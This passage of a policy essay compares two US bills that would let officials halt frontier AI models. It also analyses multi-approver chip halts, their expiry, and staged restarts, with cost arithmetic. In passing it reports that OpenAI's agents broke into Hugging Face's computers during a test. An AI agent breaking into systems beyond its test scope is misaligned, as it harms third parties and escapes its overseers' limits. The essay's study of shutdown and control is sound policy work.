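| When an order is possible | After an incident | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even without an incident |
| What the order can stop | Lists running the model, users' access and the whole system; does not mention training | Development, deployment and internal use |
| First challenge | Petition within 48 hours; the order stays in force | Request for a hearing within 10 days; the order stays in force |
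| Court review | On request within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| When the order ends | No date | After 45 days if provisional and 90 if final; final orders are renewable |
| Maximum civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The Kill Switch Act would apply to large commercial providers and require them to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. When writing the detailed requirements, the Secretary would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't make either a condition of an emergency order, which would only have to be "proportionate" to the incident. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the government would check that it had complied.

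Providers would also need to be able to suspend individual accounts, so that an authority could halt one group of users without cutting off the rest. This would work only if the company knew who those users were, and in June Anthropic didn't.

The incident requirement can delay a halt order. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, five times as long as the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted. The government could act sooner if it heard from someone else. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached another company's computers, but a dispute over that could delay the order during an emergency.

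The FRONTIER Act allows an earlier halt but requires a greater danger, a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Hugging Face intrusion may not have qualified on its first day. The Secretary can act on a preliminary determination, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too close to allow it. A company whose AI system shows warning signs might therefore face an order within hours, but only if officials already have the evidence.

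The bill's power over training is less clear than it appears in the table. The bill covers the "development" of a *frontier model*, defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. An unfinished run at 4 × 10^25 has not reached that figure. However, the definition of a developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover unfinished runs. Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so a growing number of dangerous runs could fall outside the law as training methods improve. The MIRI draft's limit is 100 times lower.

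An order under the FRONTIER Act would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer continue the prohibited work, which could include a cloud company that rents out the chips. By default, the order would apply to modified copies of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, which would make it harder for a developer to resume the same work under another name.

To keep officials from bypassing these procedures, the bill would make its emergency section the only way for any part of the US government, including the President, to restrict a frontier developer on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the export order was invalid. The government might have answered that its concern was foreign access, not catastrophic risk, and the outcome would have depended on a letter that nobody outside had seen.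 The same clause would conflict with the Kill Switch Act unless Congress amended one of them.

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House committees on energy and commerce and on science in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A proposed amendment in the UK Parliament instead concerns shutting down data centres. Such a power could stop a training run without anyone having to decide whether the model counts as a frontier model, but it could also stop every other customer's work at the site.

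### Why a halt should expire

If a halt lasts until approvers agree to end it, the few who started it may be able to keep it going. Suppose any three of seven approvers can halt a site, but five must sign to release it. The three who halted it can prevent its release forever by refusing to sign. If the halt instead expires after 24 hours unless five approvers sign to extend it, the same three can stop the site for a day but must persuade two others to continue the halt.

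Expiry also lets officials act on weak evidence, because they will soon have to produce better evidence or release the chips. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. A final order needs a written finding with the facts behind it, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Officials also have to state in advance what would end the order, and decide within 14 days on any request from the developer to lift it.

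Under the Kill Switch Act, it is mostly up to the company to get an order ended. If the company asks for reconsideration and the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the bill treats the silence as a refusal. The company can then go to court, but the order would remain in force unless the court intervened, so an official could leave a mistaken order in place by doing nothing.

The right time limit depends on what the halt stops. Forty-five days may be reasonable for one company's model, since officials have to hold a hearing and examine technical evidence. If an authority stopped a fleet of one million chips for that long, the lost work would cost $3.2 billion at $3 per chip-hour. A final order could add 90 days and bring the total to $9.7 billion. Someone should therefore have to confirm a general halt on chips within hours or days.

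The first period also has to be long enough to collect the signatures for an extension. In the earlier example, the fifth of seven approvers signed after 8 hours and the seventh after 60. A 24-hour halt would leave time for an extension that needs five signatures, but would lapse if all seven were required. Approvers could begin discussing an extension as soon as the halt starts.

A short halt is still open to abuse if the same approvers can repeat it. If three states stopped a rival's 100,000 chips every day for 45 days, it would cost the rival $324 million. The FRONTIER Act doesn't allow a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A chip can't determine whether the facts are different, but it could limit how often it accepts a halt. For example, it might accept only one three-signature halt in any 30 days and require five signatures for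 any further halt in that period. This would still allow a second halt in an emergency if enough approvers agreed.

Expiry has a serious drawback when the danger is real. If three of the seven approvers are the accused state and its allies, they can block a five-signature extension, and the dangerous job resumes after a day. One possible compromise is to return the suspected chips to the baseline ruleset when the halt expires, which would allow small-scale work but not a large training run. Approvers would need to agree on this in advance and set a separate time limit for the restrictions. Any default carries some risk, because a deadlock could leave a dangerous job running or harmless chips idle.

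### Restarting in stages

Engineers can stage a restart even when they had no time to stage the halt, because the dangerous job stays stopped while they wait. Delaying the halt would have let it continue. The main loss from a slow restart is the work that the idle chips would have done, which is much easier to estimate than the harm from an emergency.

Suppose engineers release 1% of the million chips and wait an hour, increase this to 10% and wait two hours, then increase it to 50% and wait three hours before releasing the rest. Compared with releasing every chip at once, the lost work would cost

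$3 million × (0.99 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 3) ≈ $12.9 million.

If an unstaged restart went wrong and kept the whole fleet down for another five days, it would cost $360 million. If engineers would catch the fault in the first 1% of the fleet, the six-hour staged restart is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault is above about 3.6%. Shortening the stages to 10, 20 and 30 minutes would reduce the cost of staging to about $2.1 million and the break-even chance to 0.6%. The chance of a fault after a first full-scale halt seems likely to be higher than that.

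A staged restart could reveal chips that no longer accept commands or a licensing service that can't handle the demand. It would also show whether the danger returns. If attacks resume after engineers release one group of clusters, the engineers have a good idea of where to look and need to stop only a small part of the fleet again.

The order of release should depend on how much each cluster is needed and whether it is suspected of involvement in the emergency. Engineers could begin with a few clusters whose owners can tolerate another failure, because essential services might not be suitable test cases. Hospitals and other essential services could come next if their chips have no connection to the emergency. Suspected clusters should wait until inspectors have examined them. The Commerce Department similarly restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations responsible for critical infrastructure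 before lifting the controls.

Rival states may argue about who restarts first, just as they may argue about who updates first. Releasing the same share of each state's chips that aren't under suspicion at each stage would reduce the advantage of restarting first, although a state with only a few large clusters can't easily release exactly 1% of its chips.

If a stop command expires at the same time on every chip, the entire fleet restarts at once, accidentally bypassing the staged rollout. Engineers could avoid this by giving groups of chips different expiry times, spread evenly over six hours, for example. The average chip would then wait an extra three hours, at a cost of about $9 million for the fleet. If the first groups failed to restart properly, approvers could extend the halt for the others while engineers found the fault.
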